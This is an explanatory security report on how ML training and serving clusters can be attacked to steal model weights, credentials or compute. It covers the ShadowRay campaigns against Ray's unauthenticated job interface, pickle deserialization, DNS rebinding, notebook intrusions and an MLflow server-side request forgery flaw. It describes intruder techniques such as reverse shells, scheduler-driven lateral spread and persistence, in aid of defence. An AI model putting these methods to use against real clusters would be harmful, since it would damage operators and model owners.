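# The attack surface of machine-learning training and serving clusters, and how well ATT&CK and weight-theft catalogs describe it

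## The parts of a GPU cluster and the two kinds of threat list

A GPU cluster is a group of servers that work together on jobs too large for one machine, especially training and running AI models. Each server, or node, holds several graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once, and a fast private network connects the nodes. Much of the software on these clusters is designed for a network where every machine can be trusted. Some of it lets anyone who can connect run code or read files.

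An intruder may want to use the GPUs, since computing time costs money, or to steal the passwords and keys stored on the nodes. The target specific to AI companies is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold what the model learned in training. A study of weight theft by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its layers) and computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

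Defenders can plan from two kinds of list. MITRE ATT&CK is a public knowledge base of what intruders do when they attack a network. A weight-theft catalog, such as RAND's, lists the ways someone could steal a model. Whether either helps the operator of a GPU cluster depends on where the weights and the keys are.

### One model's path

Suppose a company trains a language model and then sells access to it. A researcher starts in a notebook, a web page where she types code and sees the results underneath. The code runs on a server in or beside the cluster, with her permissions. There may be no weights yet, or the server's disk may hold a copy of an older model that she plans to train further.

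She sends the run to a scheduler, the software that decides which job gets which machine and GPU. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on the open models of the same name, describes a custom submission tool built around Slurm, a scheduler common on supercomputers. Cloud clusters usually use Kubernetes, which runs programs in containers. A container packages a program with its libraries but shares the host machine's operating-system kernel. A scheduler stores no weights, but it can start code on every node, so its job-submission interface (the network address that accepts code to run) is more useful to an intruder than access to most disks.

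The scheduler then starts workers, typically one process per GPU. In a large run, each worker keeps a slice of the weights in GPU memory, along with the optimizer state, which consists of running averages that the training algorithm uses to compute its next adjustment. After each batch of text, the workers exchange gradients, which they use to work out how far and in which direction to move each weight. This exchange takes a lot of bandwidth. Each K2-Horizon node had eight network adapters of 400 gigabits per second, one for each GPU.

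Hardware fails often at this scale, so the workers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights, often with the optimizer state. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 523 checkpoint saves over 55 days on a cluster of 63 nodes and 504 GPUs, with about one every 2.2 hours in the main phase. In each save, the job's sixty nodes wrote about 20 GB apiece, or roughly 1.2 TB together. The files went to shared storage that every node could read over the network, and storage use grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB, mostly because checkpoints piled up.

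In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the full checkpoint, 923 GB with all the optimizer state, went to a fast disk inside the training node, and a separate file of about 225 GB held only the weights, for serving and testing. Each save also duplicated about 940 GiB in memory per node and held the copies until the file was complete, a problem the engineers later fixed. The K2-Horizon team deleted old checkpoints but kept one every 5,000 steps or so, and a scheduled job uploaded finished ones to Amazon S3, an object store, which returns files by name over the network to anyone with the right key. So while a model is still in training, its weights may be in GPU memory, in CPU memory, on a shared file system and in a cloud account.

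RAND argues that the size of frontier models, which run to terabytes, makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. That is plausible at the edge of the cluster but much less so inside it. When the 504-GPU cluster started a job, its nodes together read about 230 GB per second from storage, so a 225 GB weights file would equal about one second of ordinary traffic. If the cluster routinely uploads to a cloud store, copying is harder to notice at the edge too, because large outbound transfers are normal.

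The last three steps move the model from research into production. An experiment tracker such as MLflow or Weights & Biases records each run's settings, results and the location of its output files. The team picks the best run and enters it in a model registry, a catalogue of finished versions that serving systems fetch weights from. An inference server such as vLLM copies the chosen version to its own disk or straight into CPU memory, then into GPU memory, and answers customers' requests for as long as the model is offered. Inference doesn't use the optimizer state, so the server's copy is smaller than a full training checkpoint but still contains all that a thief needs.

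### Credentials along the way

Model weights are rarely left open to the public, so an intruder usually needs a credential, a secret that proves to a system who is asking. Both people and software have credentials. A person's might be a password, a login key or an access token for the tracker. In Kubernetes, every program runs under an identity called a service account. Kubernetes puts a token for that account in a file inside the container unless an administrator turns this off. Any code in the container can read the file and act as the account. The harm this can do depends on the permissions an administrator has given the account, which may be none or may cover the whole cluster.

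Cloud credentials give access to storage buckets and databases and can be used to rent machines. Some are long-lived keys that operators keep in configuration files or environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts. Others are short-lived keys that programs on a rented machine get from the cloud's metadata service, at an address only that machine can reach. Automatic upload of checkpoints to S3 needs a credential of either kind, and a key that can write checkpoints can often read them too.

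A flaw in MinIO, an object store that companies run on their own machines, exposed those settings to outsiders. In a multi-node deployment, an address that MinIO's nodes used to check on one another also accepted requests from outsiders and returned all the environment variables. A mirror of the *CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* describes the effect as information disclosure, which understates the severity if the variables include the store's administrator password. The fix was to install the vendor's update and change every secret that the variables had held.

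The arrangement below is typical, and a careful operator can remove a good part of the third column.

| Part | Where the weights lie | Credentials within reach of code running there |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Local disk, if the work starts from an existing model | The researcher's own: cluster login, cloud keys, tracker token |
| Scheduler | Nowhere | Authority to start jobs as other users; in Kubernetes, stored secrets |
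| Training workers | GPU memory, CPU memory, sometimes local disk | The job's environment variables, a service-account token, storage keys |
| Checkpoint store | Shared file system or object store | The store's own administrator secrets |
| Experiment tracker | Usually elsewhere, with the path on record; sometimes a copy | Keys to the storage that holds output files |
| Model registry | Object store | Keys to read, and sometimes replace, released versions |
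| Inference server | Local disk, CPU memory, GPU memory | Registry and storage keys, a service-account token |

### The trusted-network assumption

Many of these parts require no credentials because their designers made the trusted-network assumption, which is that only friendly machines can reach the service. Ray, a framework for running Python programs across many machines, is the clearest example because its maintainers state the assumption outright. Ray's *Security* page warns that anyone who can reach the Dashboard, the Jobs service or the Client can run arbitrary code on the cluster. The maintainers make whoever runs the network responsible for isolation, and note that Ray cannot distinguish a tuning experiment from the installation of a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence. Since version 2.52.0, operators can turn on a login token, which the maintainers present as an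 extra layer of protection and not a substitute for a closed network.

PyTorch, the library most researchers use to write their models, has the same design in the part that links workers. Its developers left out authorization and encryption for speed, and its distributed features accept connections from anywhere and execute the work they receive. vLLM uses those features between the nodes of a large inference server, so it also depends on a trusted network.

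There is a reasonable case for assuming that the network is friendly, because a login check on every message between GPUs takes time, and a program built to run submitted code can't tell good code from bad. But the assumption is fragile. Five organisations, including a telecoms company, a model developer and a storage vendor, jointly operated the 504-GPU cluster, and every node ran four small monitoring services besides the training job. One stolen laptop or misconfigured firewall rule is enough to let an outsider onto the network. A service that answers from the public internet is an exposed instance, whether or not anyone can exploit it.

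The stranger gets remote code execution, the ability to run code of their choice on a machine over the network. The code has the rights of the program that ran it. On a training node, that usually gives access to the job's checkpoints and every credential in its row of the table.

An attacker can also achieve remote code execution through data that a program loads. To send or save an object such as a list or a trained model, a program turns it into a string of bytes, and the receiver rebuilds the object from them, which is called deserialization. Python's usual format for this is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and one permitted instruction calls a named function with given arguments. This lets pickle restore almost any Python object, but it also lets the author of a hostile file run code while the file is still loading, before the receiving program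 has looked at the result. Loading untrusted data this way is known as unsafe deserialization. According to Python's manual, the pickle module "is not secure" and people should unpickle only data they trust.

Machine learning is unusually exposed to attacks through pickle, because PyTorch has long saved models in pickle form and Ray uses a relative of pickle, cloudpickle, throughout. Loading a model file from a stranger can therefore run the stranger's code. PyTorch's developers added a loading mode meant to accept only weights, and users thought it was safe until a researcher showed that a crafted file could still run code, according to an advisory in OSV's *PyTorch* record. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. A file format such as safetensors is a stronger defense because it stores only numbers and their labels, with no instructions for an attacker to abuse.

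### How a flaw gets a number

Defenders track flaws by CVE number, an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program. Someone who finds a flaw reports it to a CVE Numbering Authority, which may be the software's vendor, an open-source project or a research group. If the authority decides that the report describes a vulnerability, it reserves a number and publishes a record with a description and at least one public reference.

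That decision is the hard part for clusters. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, authorities should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities but may leave out defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. A documented warning can therefore keep an insecure default off the list, even though the warning does not stop an intruder who has reached the network. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* page gives an example, a deserialization flaw in PyTorch's feature for calling functions on other machines. The security team for Debian, a version of Linux, marked it a non-issue because PyTorch's developers document the feature as internal only. The team added that a similar entry, CVE-2024-5480, had already been rejected.

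CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update. A failed attempt counts as exploitation, even against a decoy machine, but scanning and published demonstrations do not. Each entry in the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* lists the product and the flaw, the required action, the date of listing, the due date for federal agencies, and whether ransomware gangs are known to use the flaw. It has no field for who the victims were or what the attackers took.

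0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, an independent tracker, counted 1,814 entries with a due date in early December 2026. The catalog includes flaws in machine-learning tools, such as one in MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images, which CISA added on November 23 (0dayNews, *KEV Change Log*). Federal agencies' deadlines used to depend only on whether a flaw was listed. Since June, they have also depended on whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them (CISA, 2026). But a service that lacks a login by design, and therefore has no CVE number, cannot enter the catalog however often attackers use it. An operator could therefore patch every KEV entry on time and still leave a job-submission interface open to the internet.

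### Two lists with different purposes

ATT&CK describes attackers' behaviour, so it does not depend on CVE numbers. MITRE, the non-profit that also helps run the CVE program, started it in 2013 to record how intruders act on Windows networks and to test whether sensors would catch them. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the attacker's aim, such as obtaining credentials; a technique as the general way of reaching it, such as reading them from files; and a procedure as what a particular attacker did in a particular case. MITRE arranges the techniques in matrices, which are tables with a column for each tactic. Each matrix covers one platform or a group of platforms, and the platforms include containers and rented cloud infrastructure. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

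A weight-theft catalog starts with the model weights and lists ways to steal them. RAND's lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, which range from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Its researchers drew on published work and interviews with 32 experts, then estimated how feasible each vector is for five grades of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. RAND used these estimates to define five security levels, each a set of protections that a company would need against one grade of attacker. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applied the same method to research know-how and identified 44 vectors.

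ATT&CK and RAND's catalog both rest mostly on evidence of real attacks. RAND found evidence that nearly all of its 38 attack vectors had been used against some digital system. It included the rest because most of the experts who commented thought them "nascent but likely", or because several experts testified to attacks that never became public. MITRE relies mainly on public reports of intrusions, but it also accepts published research on new techniques that resemble what attackers already do.

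The two lists differ mainly in purpose. ATT&CK helps people recognise an intruder, so it needs behaviour that someone has seen and can look for again. RAND wanted to know what protection a company should build before a theft happens. In 2024 it could point to only one leak of a leading model, arguably two, so a list of observed weight thefts would have been nearly empty. RAND also warned that the public record understates what capable states do, since many of their operations stay hidden for years. It considered using ATT&CK's structure but decided against it, partly to keep the focus on weights and partly to avoid extra vocabulary for readers who don't work in security.

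## Ray's job-submission interface and the ShadowRay campaigns

AI companies use Ray to train, tune and serve models that are too large for one machine. Anyscale, the company that maintains it, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users. Despite the maintainers' warnings, many operators have exposed Ray clusters to the open internet, and attackers have been finding them since at least September 2023.

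### The head node and the missing login

A Ray cluster has one head node, which keeps track of the others, and any number of worker nodes, which join by contacting it. The head node also serves the dashboard, a web page where developers monitor the cluster and investigate failures. Ray Jobs, the job-submission interface, runs alongside the dashboard. A developer sends it a command, usually one that starts a Python script, and the cluster runs it. The script can request processors and GPUs on any node. The command doesn't have to involve Python, so anyone who can submit a job can do roughly what a person at the machine's command line can do. The dashboard keeps a history of the jobs and their output.

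Until November 2025, Ray had no built-in authentication for its job-submission interface. Operators had to restrict access with firewalls or put a separate authentication server in front of the dashboard.

In late 2023 the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four but declined to call the fifth, the missing login on Ray Jobs (CVE-2023-48022), a flaw. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company describes Ray as a service for running arbitrary code remotely, so it places the security boundary outside the cluster. For example, one of the bugs it fixed let a malformed web address make the dashboard run code, but this gave an attacker no new power because anyone who could send that address could also submit the same code as a job.

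Anyscale had considered adding a login but held back because it feared that users would rely on what might be only a "facade of security" and neglect the network around the cluster. It still promised to add one later as an optional extra layer.

### The first campaign

In March 2024 Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, reported that intruders had been using the open interface for about seven months. It named the flaw and the attacks ShadowRay. The oldest trace was a job from September 5, 2023, twelve weeks before the lack of a login requirement received a CVE number. The job opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that gives the attacker a command line.

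The victims included universities, medical and biopharma companies, cryptocurrency businesses and video-analytics firms. Oligo counted hundreds of compromised clusters, while Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reported 315 affected hosts. MITRE later gave the campaign its own ATT&CK entry.

Most of the clusters that Oligo examined already had cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells on them. The intruders installed the widely available mining programs XMRig and NBMiner, as well as Java programs that mined a coin called Zephyr. In one Zephyr mining pool, whose members share the proceeds, an account that Oligo traced to the attackers ranked 148th of 3,216.

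Oligo estimated that the machines and computing power attackers might have reached were worth almost a billion dollars. This figure depends on cloud rental prices, which ran as high as $858,480 a year for one GPU machine, and is a poor estimate of what the miners earned or the victims lost.

The secrets on the machines were probably worth more to a patient intruder than the mined cryptocurrency. Oligo found production database passwords, private SSH keys that give command-line access to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. It also found tokens for Hugging Face, a site where developers publish and download models, which would have let an attacker replace a company's models with altered ones. Some clusters held the keys to their owners' cloud accounts. In at least one, the software that manages Ray on Kubernetes had administrator rights over the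 whole Kubernetes cluster.

The attackers could access nearly all of this, but that doesn't show they stole it. The clearest evidence that they took something comes from job histories, which showed intruders printing the file of password hashes, the scrambled form in which Linux stores passwords, several times. Oligo wrote that an attacker "could" steal models or tamper with them during training, but it described no case in which one had.

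### ShadowRay 2.0

In November 2025, Oligo researchers Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) described a new campaign in *ShadowRay 2.0*. The attackers were different and used the name IronErn440, but they used the same entry point as before. The researchers thought the campaign could have been running since September 2024.

To find clusters that would run their code, the attackers first sent a tiny job to addresses across the internet. The job only made the receiving cluster contact a server they were watching, which revealed the cluster's address. The server belonged to a free callback service that security testers built for legitimate work, and the attackers in the first campaign had used it too.

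The attackers sent more jobs to clusters that called back. These jobs identified the machine and its user, searched for Amazon cloud credentials and counted processors. Some scripts were meant only for machines with at least four processors, a minimum the attackers later raised to eight. When a script failed for lack of permission, the error message appeared in the dashboard's job history, where the attackers could read it and send a corrected version. The scripts contained many explanatory comments like those chatbots leave in code, and Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded that a language model had probably written them.

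The attackers used Ray's scheduler to spread from the head node to the rest of the cluster. Ray lets a program list the live nodes and pin a task to a particular one, so that programmers can control where their work runs. The attackers' script listed every live node and pinned a copy of their malware to each. They needed no further password or vulnerability, because worker nodes run whatever tasks the cluster assigns them. On a network of ordinary servers, an intruder usually has to break into each machine separately.

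To keep their access, the attackers installed a scheduled task that downloaded and ran the latest version of their script every 15 minutes. They also set up background services with harmless-looking names, added commands to the file that runs whenever a user opens a shell, and put their own SSH key in the administrator's account. On one cluster a reverse shell stayed open for 22 hours. None of these footholds depends on the Ray interface, so closing the port after an intrusion does not remove the attackers. Rebuilding the nodes and replacing every secret on them is safer.

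The scripts came from public code-hosting sites, which made them easy to update. GitLab removed the attackers' account on November 5, after a report from Oligo. By November 10 the attackers had moved to GitHub. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours.

The main payoff was again cryptocurrency. The attackers mined Monero with XMRig and later added a GPU miner for a coin called Zano. One script measured the cluster's processors and GPUs and took 60% of them, which Lumelsky and Elbaz interpreted as an attempt to avoid notice. The miners also hid their GPU use from Ray's dashboard, but some compromised machines ran at 99% or 100% of their processor capacity. The largest cluster had more than a thousand nodes and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers ranked first among more than a hundred miners in the pool they used after moving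 to GitHub.

Several criminal groups competed for the same clusters. The IronErn440 scripts stopped any miner they recognized by name and any program using more than a quarter of a processor, except their own. They also blocked the addresses of rival mining pools. On some machines the attackers changed the firewall rules so that competitors could not get in the same way. The scripts often killed the victim's own jobs too.

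The attackers also used some infected clusters to run a tool that overloads websites, and others to find new victims by sending the discovery job to more Ray servers. Lumelsky and Elbaz call the growth in infected clusters exponential but don't give counts over time.

This time the attackers copied out a MySQL login they had found in a job's environment variables and configuration files. The login gave full control over a production database. Lumelsky and Elbaz also saw cloud credentials and security tokens on other compromised machines.

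Some machines held models, including PyTorch weights in pickle files. One server had access to a shared drive with a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets from several years of a company's work. The researchers say the archive would unpack to petabytes, which is hard to believe because that would require compression by a factor of at least four thousand. They also say the attackers could have stolen the models, but they don't show that anyone did.

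The data's size would not have been much of an obstacle to copying it. A steady 25 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, would move 240 GB in 22 hours, which is how long one reverse shell stayed open elsewhere in the campaign. Commands typed into a reverse shell don't appear in Ray's job history, so that history can't rule out copying. Weight theft in the two campaigns is unproven, and at least the most visible attackers behaved as if they wanted to mine cryptocurrency.

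### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

When Oligo told Anyscale about the first campaign, Anyscale called the affected clusters misconfigured and released a tool for checking them. The tool runs a script on a Ray node that lists the ports Ray uses and asks an outside server to try to connect to each. Anyscale acknowledged that a clean result doesn't prove the cluster is closed, because a firewall may forward some other outside port to Ray. It also acknowledged that a warning shows only that something answers on the port, which may not be Ray and may already require a login.

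Oligo thinks the missing login is a real vulnerability and that Anyscale's refusal to treat it as one made the harm worse. The CVE Program marks a record "disputed" when the parties disagree, without deciding who is right, and Oligo argues that many scanners ignore disputed entries. The entry in OSV, Google's database of open-source flaws, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), also lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 as affected. A scanner that compares version numbers with that entry will not flag a cluster running version 2.40, where the interface is just as open.

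Anyscale feared that a login would make people careless about network security, but people exposed their clusters to the internet without one. Some may have been following instructions, since Oligo found that Ray's Kubernetes guide and the software that manages Ray on Kubernetes both encouraged users to make the dashboard listen on all of a machine's network addresses. That setting doesn't by itself expose a dashboard to the internet, but it can leave a single firewall rule as the only protection. Anyscale's own hosted version of Ray already had a login, so the company evidently saw some use in one.

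Anyscale is right that a login can't replace isolation, because a login controls who may submit a job but not what the job does. According to Ray's security guidance, Ray doesn't try to separate jobs on the same cluster or control what individual developers may do there. Teams that need separation have to run separate clusters.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, since Lumelsky and Elbaz accept that the design is safe on a network closed to the internet. The remaining question is what the defaults should be and, in practice, who will build the closed network. Red Hat does this for customers of its OpenShift AI platform, where version 3.0 applies network restrictions around Ray clusters by default. A research group that installs Ray on rented machines has to close the network itself, and may not know that it needs to. Oligo reported that even the industry experts it consulted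 had not heard of the Jobs interface.

### Token authentication

Three days after Oligo's second report, Anyscale's Emre Saglam announced built-in token authentication in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025). It arrived in Ray 2.52.0 on November 26, 2025. The cluster and its users share one secret token, and Ray rejects any request that lacks it, including requests between its own nodes. If it had been switched on, it would have stopped both ShadowRay campaigns at the discovery stage, because the attackers' test jobs would not have run.

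Ray 2.52.0 left token authentication off unless the operator enabled it. The security company VulnCheck, crediting the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh, registered that default as a separate vulnerability, CVE-2025-34351, in *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*. Six days later, VulnCheck withdrew the number at the request of MITRE, which oversees the company within the CVE Program. The reason recorded in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, is that the report did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model and overlapped with CVE-2023-48022.

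GitHub kept its advisory on the same default, and a February 2026 copy in OSV's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025) still had a critical rating of 9.3 out of 10. Teams that follow GitHub's alerts could therefore see a severe warning while an ordinary search of the government database, which hides rejected entries, found nothing.

The maintainers have since changed the default in stages, as Ray's guide to the login explains.

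| Ray version | Cluster that a script starts on one machine | Cluster of several machines |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | No login exists | No login exists |
| 2.52.0 until 2.59 | Off unless the developer enables it | Off unless the operator enables it |
| 2.59 until 2.61 | On | The head node turns it on only if it already has a token; otherwise it starts open, with a warning |
| From 2.61 | On unless the developer disables it | On unless the operator disables it |

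The upgrade to Ray 2.61 matters most for shared clusters. According to Ray's documentation for that version, a head node won't start without a token, and a machine can't connect if its authentication setting differs from the cluster's. Operators can still turn authentication off, in which case the head node logs a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code. Upgrading takes planning because every node and client needs the token. Old, unmaintained clusters won't get the new default, and they may well be the ones left open.

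The token is also a weak credential. All users share it, so Ray can't use it to tell them apart, and it doesn't expire. Ray stores it in plaintext on each machine and sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. A job running under the same account as Ray can probably read the token file, so an intruder who gets one job to run could copy the token and use it to return later. Replacing the token requires restarting the cluster and distributing a new one.

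According to *Token Authentication*, a design document for Ray contributors, a developer who adds a new web service to Ray must also attach the login check by hand. A developer who forgot would leave that service open on a cluster whose operator believes the login covers everything, which is close to what Anyscale feared in 2023.

On Kubernetes clusters, Ray can use Kubernetes permissions instead, which lets administrators grant access to each person separately. This partly fixes the shared-secret problem, but it doesn't separate the jobs of two people who both have access.

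### The route through a developer's browser

Many developers also run Ray on their own laptops, where the dashboard accepts connections only from the laptop itself. But through a vulnerability, CVE-2025-62593, a web page could use the developer's browser to submit a job to such an instance.

Two defenses should have prevented this. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which limits what a page from one site can do with a server at another. Ray also refused any job whose User-Agent line began with "Mozilla". Every web request includes this line to identify the sending program, and in all common browsers it begins that way. Ray's developers assumed that a page's script could not change it.

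The theory was wrong because the web standard for such requests lets a script set its own User-Agent. Firefox and Safari follow the standard, but Chrome doesn't, so Chrome users were safe. Ray's source code already had a comment describing the check as "very weak", according to OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025).

The attackers get past the same-origin policy with DNS rebinding. Browsers identify a site largely by its domain name, and whoever owns the name controls which IP address it leads to. After the developer opens the attackers' page, the attackers point the name to the developer's own machine. The browser then treats the local Ray instance as part of the attackers' site and lets the page send it a job. The developer only has to visit the page, or a page that shows a malicious advertisement.

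The job runs with the developer's rights on a machine that probably holds a cluster login, cloud keys and a tracker token. An attacker can also use the browser to reach Ray clusters elsewhere on a company's private network, even though they are kept off the internet as the maintainers advise. The trusted-network assumption fails even when the firewall is configured correctly, because the trusted machines include laptops used to browse the web.

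An Oligo researcher had suggested that a script could change the User-Agent. Leitschuh, then at the security company Socket, added the rebinding step, built a working attack and reported it to Ray's maintainers. Version 2.52.0 replaced the old check with controls on where a browser request comes from. The token login also helps, because a hostile page can't read or guess the token. The advisory's severity score is 9.4 out of 10, in the critical range. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* has a lower rating, "Important", because the attack works only if someone visits a malicious page.

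On August 17, 2026, CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to act. Anyscale agreed that the listing was accurate and told users to upgrade (Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*). Upgrading to Ray 2.52.0 by August 20 would have met the deadline and blocked attacks through the browser. But the Jobs interface would still have required no login unless someone turned on token authentication, so a cluster that strangers could reach directly would have remained as exposed as those in the ShadowRay campaigns.

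CISA doesn't publish the evidence behind its listings, as The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* points out. The most detailed public account of attempted exploitation is Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet*, from the security company Bitsight. It analyses the traffic that operators of the RondoDox botnet (a network of hijacked machines) sent to Bitsight's decoy machines between May 2025 and February 2026. The operators tried 174 different vulnerabilities, often several against the same machine. Their attempts on Ray began on November 24, 2025, two days before the CVE record appeared, probably because a demonstration was already public.

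Those attempts could not have worked. The RondoDox operators sent requests directly from their servers to machines on the internet, without a browser, but used a User-Agent beginning with "Mozilla", which Ray's old check blocked. A direct request to an exposed Ray server needs no browser trick, as the ShadowRay attackers had been showing for two years. In effect, the operators were attempting the direct access that CVE-2023-48022 describes, with a User-Agent that triggered the one check that would block them.

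By early January 2026 they had cut their list from about forty vulnerabilities to two, neither of them the Ray flaw. CISA counts failed attempts, so these could be enough to justify a listing. CISA may also have seen something else in the six months between the end of Godinho's data and CISA's announcement. Neither Godinho nor Saglam describes a successful attack on a developer through the browser.

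## Notebooks, experiment trackers and checkpoint stores

A notebook server is designed to give anyone who logs in roughly the same power that an open Ray interface gives strangers. Jupyter, the most widely used notebook software, starts a process called a kernel that runs whatever code the browser sends, and it usually offers a terminal in the browser as well. Jupyter's developers write that they don't want to limit what a notebook can do, because its purpose is to run arbitrary code. Someone at the notebook can therefore read every file that the researcher's account can read, plus the environment variables and any service-account token in the container. Those files include the model weights if the server mounts the team's checkpoint folder.

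### What the notebook token protects

Jupyter generates a long random token when the server starts and by default rejects requests without it. This keeps out strangers who find the server's address and blocks the kind of browser attack that worked against Ray.

The token doesn't restrict its holder, because Jupyter lets every logged-in user do everything by default. Jupyter has an optional permission system, but turning it on adds limited protection, because a user who can run code can in practice do everything else.

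Tokens also leak easily. Jupyter prints the token at startup as part of a web address, which people send to colleagues. On a shared cluster, a researcher often starts the notebook as a scheduled job, so the address ends up in the job's log file, which others may be able to read. Some users remove the login altogether by setting both the token and the password to blank. Jupyter's developers advise against this unless something else checks who is connecting, but internet-wide scans still find notebooks without a login.

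In October 2023 the security company Cado described Qubitstrike, a campaign whose operators broke into open Jupyter servers, installed cryptocurrency miners and searched the machines for Amazon and Google cloud credentials.

Marimo, a newer notebook program, let anyone who could reach its server open a command line without logging in (CVE-2026-39987). Its maintainers explained in April 2026 that the browser terminal did not authenticate users, although other connections to the server did, according to The Hacker News (2026). Version 0.23.0 fixed the flaw. Sysdig, a cloud security company, saw the first attack 9 hours and 41 minutes after the announcement, before anyone had published a demonstration of the exploit. The intruder finished stealing credentials in less than three minutes.

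A later intruder on a Marimo server went further. The intruder used an Amazon key found on the machine to fetch a private SSH key from Amazon's service for storing secrets, then logged in to a bastion host, the guarded machine through which staff enter a private network. *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (The Hacker News, 2026) takes its headline from the last run of this chain. That run came about six hours after the intruder's first connection, in a nine-hour session of more than 850 commands. Eight seconds is how long the finished script took to run, and a defender watching the notebook had about six hours before then to notice the intruder. Sysdig also mentions a trap that the intruder avoided, so the whole environment may have been a decoy.

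Network isolation would have stopped both intruders at the start. If a notebook has to be reachable, it should hold no long-lived cloud keys, since the key on the Marimo server let the intruder move from that one machine into the network.

### How an experiment tracker leads to the checkpoints

MLflow calls any file that a training run produces, including its weights, an artifact. It keeps the settings and results in a database and the artifacts in a separate store, which may be a local disk, a shared folder or a cloud bucket. The database records where each run's artifacts are, so someone who can read only the database can still learn where the team's checkpoints are stored.

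A researcher's program can fetch the files in two ways. By default, the tracker acts as a proxy, collecting the file from the store with its own credentials and passing it on. The researcher needs no storage keys, and administrators can control access in one place. But everyone who can use the tracker also gets its access to the artifacts, as MLflow's *Artifact Stores* warns. Alternatively, the tracker only tells the program where the file is, and the program fetches it with its own keys. This spreads storage keys across laptops and training nodes, and MLflow's developers consider it weaker for access control.

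A login limits who can use an experiment tracker. Without one, anyone who can connect to the server can use the tracker, which exposes every checkpoint that the server's credentials can read.

By default, the tracker accepts connections only from its own machine. To share it with a team or run it in a container, an operator usually has to make it listen on other network addresses, which doesn't add a login. For production servers, MLflow recommends a VPN or a reverse proxy that checks users before passing on their requests. It also has an optional built-in password login. Like Ray, MLflow relies on a trusted network, but to a lesser degree because its default setting is safe.

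Some less obvious MLflow behaviour puts more checkpoints within an attacker's reach. When a researcher deletes a run, MLflow keeps the files so that the run can be restored, until an operator runs a separate clean-up. Switching an existing tracker to proxy mode affects only new experiments, so old ones still need storage keys on the researchers' machines. Recent versions can also issue a temporary link that lets a browser download directly from Amazon's storage, without the data passing through the tracker. Anyone who has the link can use it, for five minutes by default.

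A cluster can send checkpoints to an outsider on its own if its experiment tracker still uses the name of a deleted storage bucket. Amazon bucket names are unique across all customers, so after a company deletes a bucket, someone else can create one with the same name, and the tracker would then send new artifacts there. MLflow has a setting that makes Amazon reject the transfer if the bucket belongs to the wrong account, but an operator has to turn it on.

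MLflow also includes a model registry. Each entry holds a name, a version number and a source, the location of the model's files. Serving systems load whatever the chosen entry points to, so an intruder who can add or change entries may be able to serve customers an altered model. Operators can set a pattern that restricts sources to approved locations, but by default MLflow applies no such pattern.

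### CVE-2026-64849

In August 2026 attackers began exploiting a flaw in MLflow's registry webhooks, which are automatic messages sent to another program's web address when the registry changes. A team might use one to start tests whenever a new model version appears. A user who sets up a webhook can ask MLflow to send a trial message. MLflow sent it and showed the user the reply.

On a server without a login, any outsider could do the same and choose the address. Attackers could therefore make MLflow send requests that they couldn't send themselves, which is known as server-side request forgery. Their main target was the temporary keys from the cloud's metadata service, which accepted these requests because they came from the right machine.

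MLflow's developers had already fixed a version of the flaw in which MLflow accepted any webhook address. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026) describes that version, and a similar flaw has a CVE number from 2023. But the check they added covered only the address that the user typed in. According to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official CVE record, MLflow followed redirects without checking where they led. It also looked up the domain name again before sending, so the name's owner could change its destination after the check. That second gap allowed DNS rebinding, the method used against Ray's dashboard, though here the target was a server instead of a browser.

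The flaw became public on August 2 but had no CVE number until August 17, so defenders who rely on CVE numbers had none to search for in the meantime. Attacks began within hours of the number's release, according to the security company watchTowr. CISA added the flaw to its catalog on August 19.

Despite the headlines, it is unclear whether anyone lost real credentials. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* quotes watchTowr warning that attackers were using the flaw to extract cloud credentials and secrets. In Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026), watchTowr's Yordan Ganchev says that the evidence comes from decoy machines and shows attempts. Neither article names a victim. The attempts show that attackers wanted credentials and secrets, which the flaw would have given them on a suitably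 configured server, but no public account describes a stolen credential being used to steal a model.

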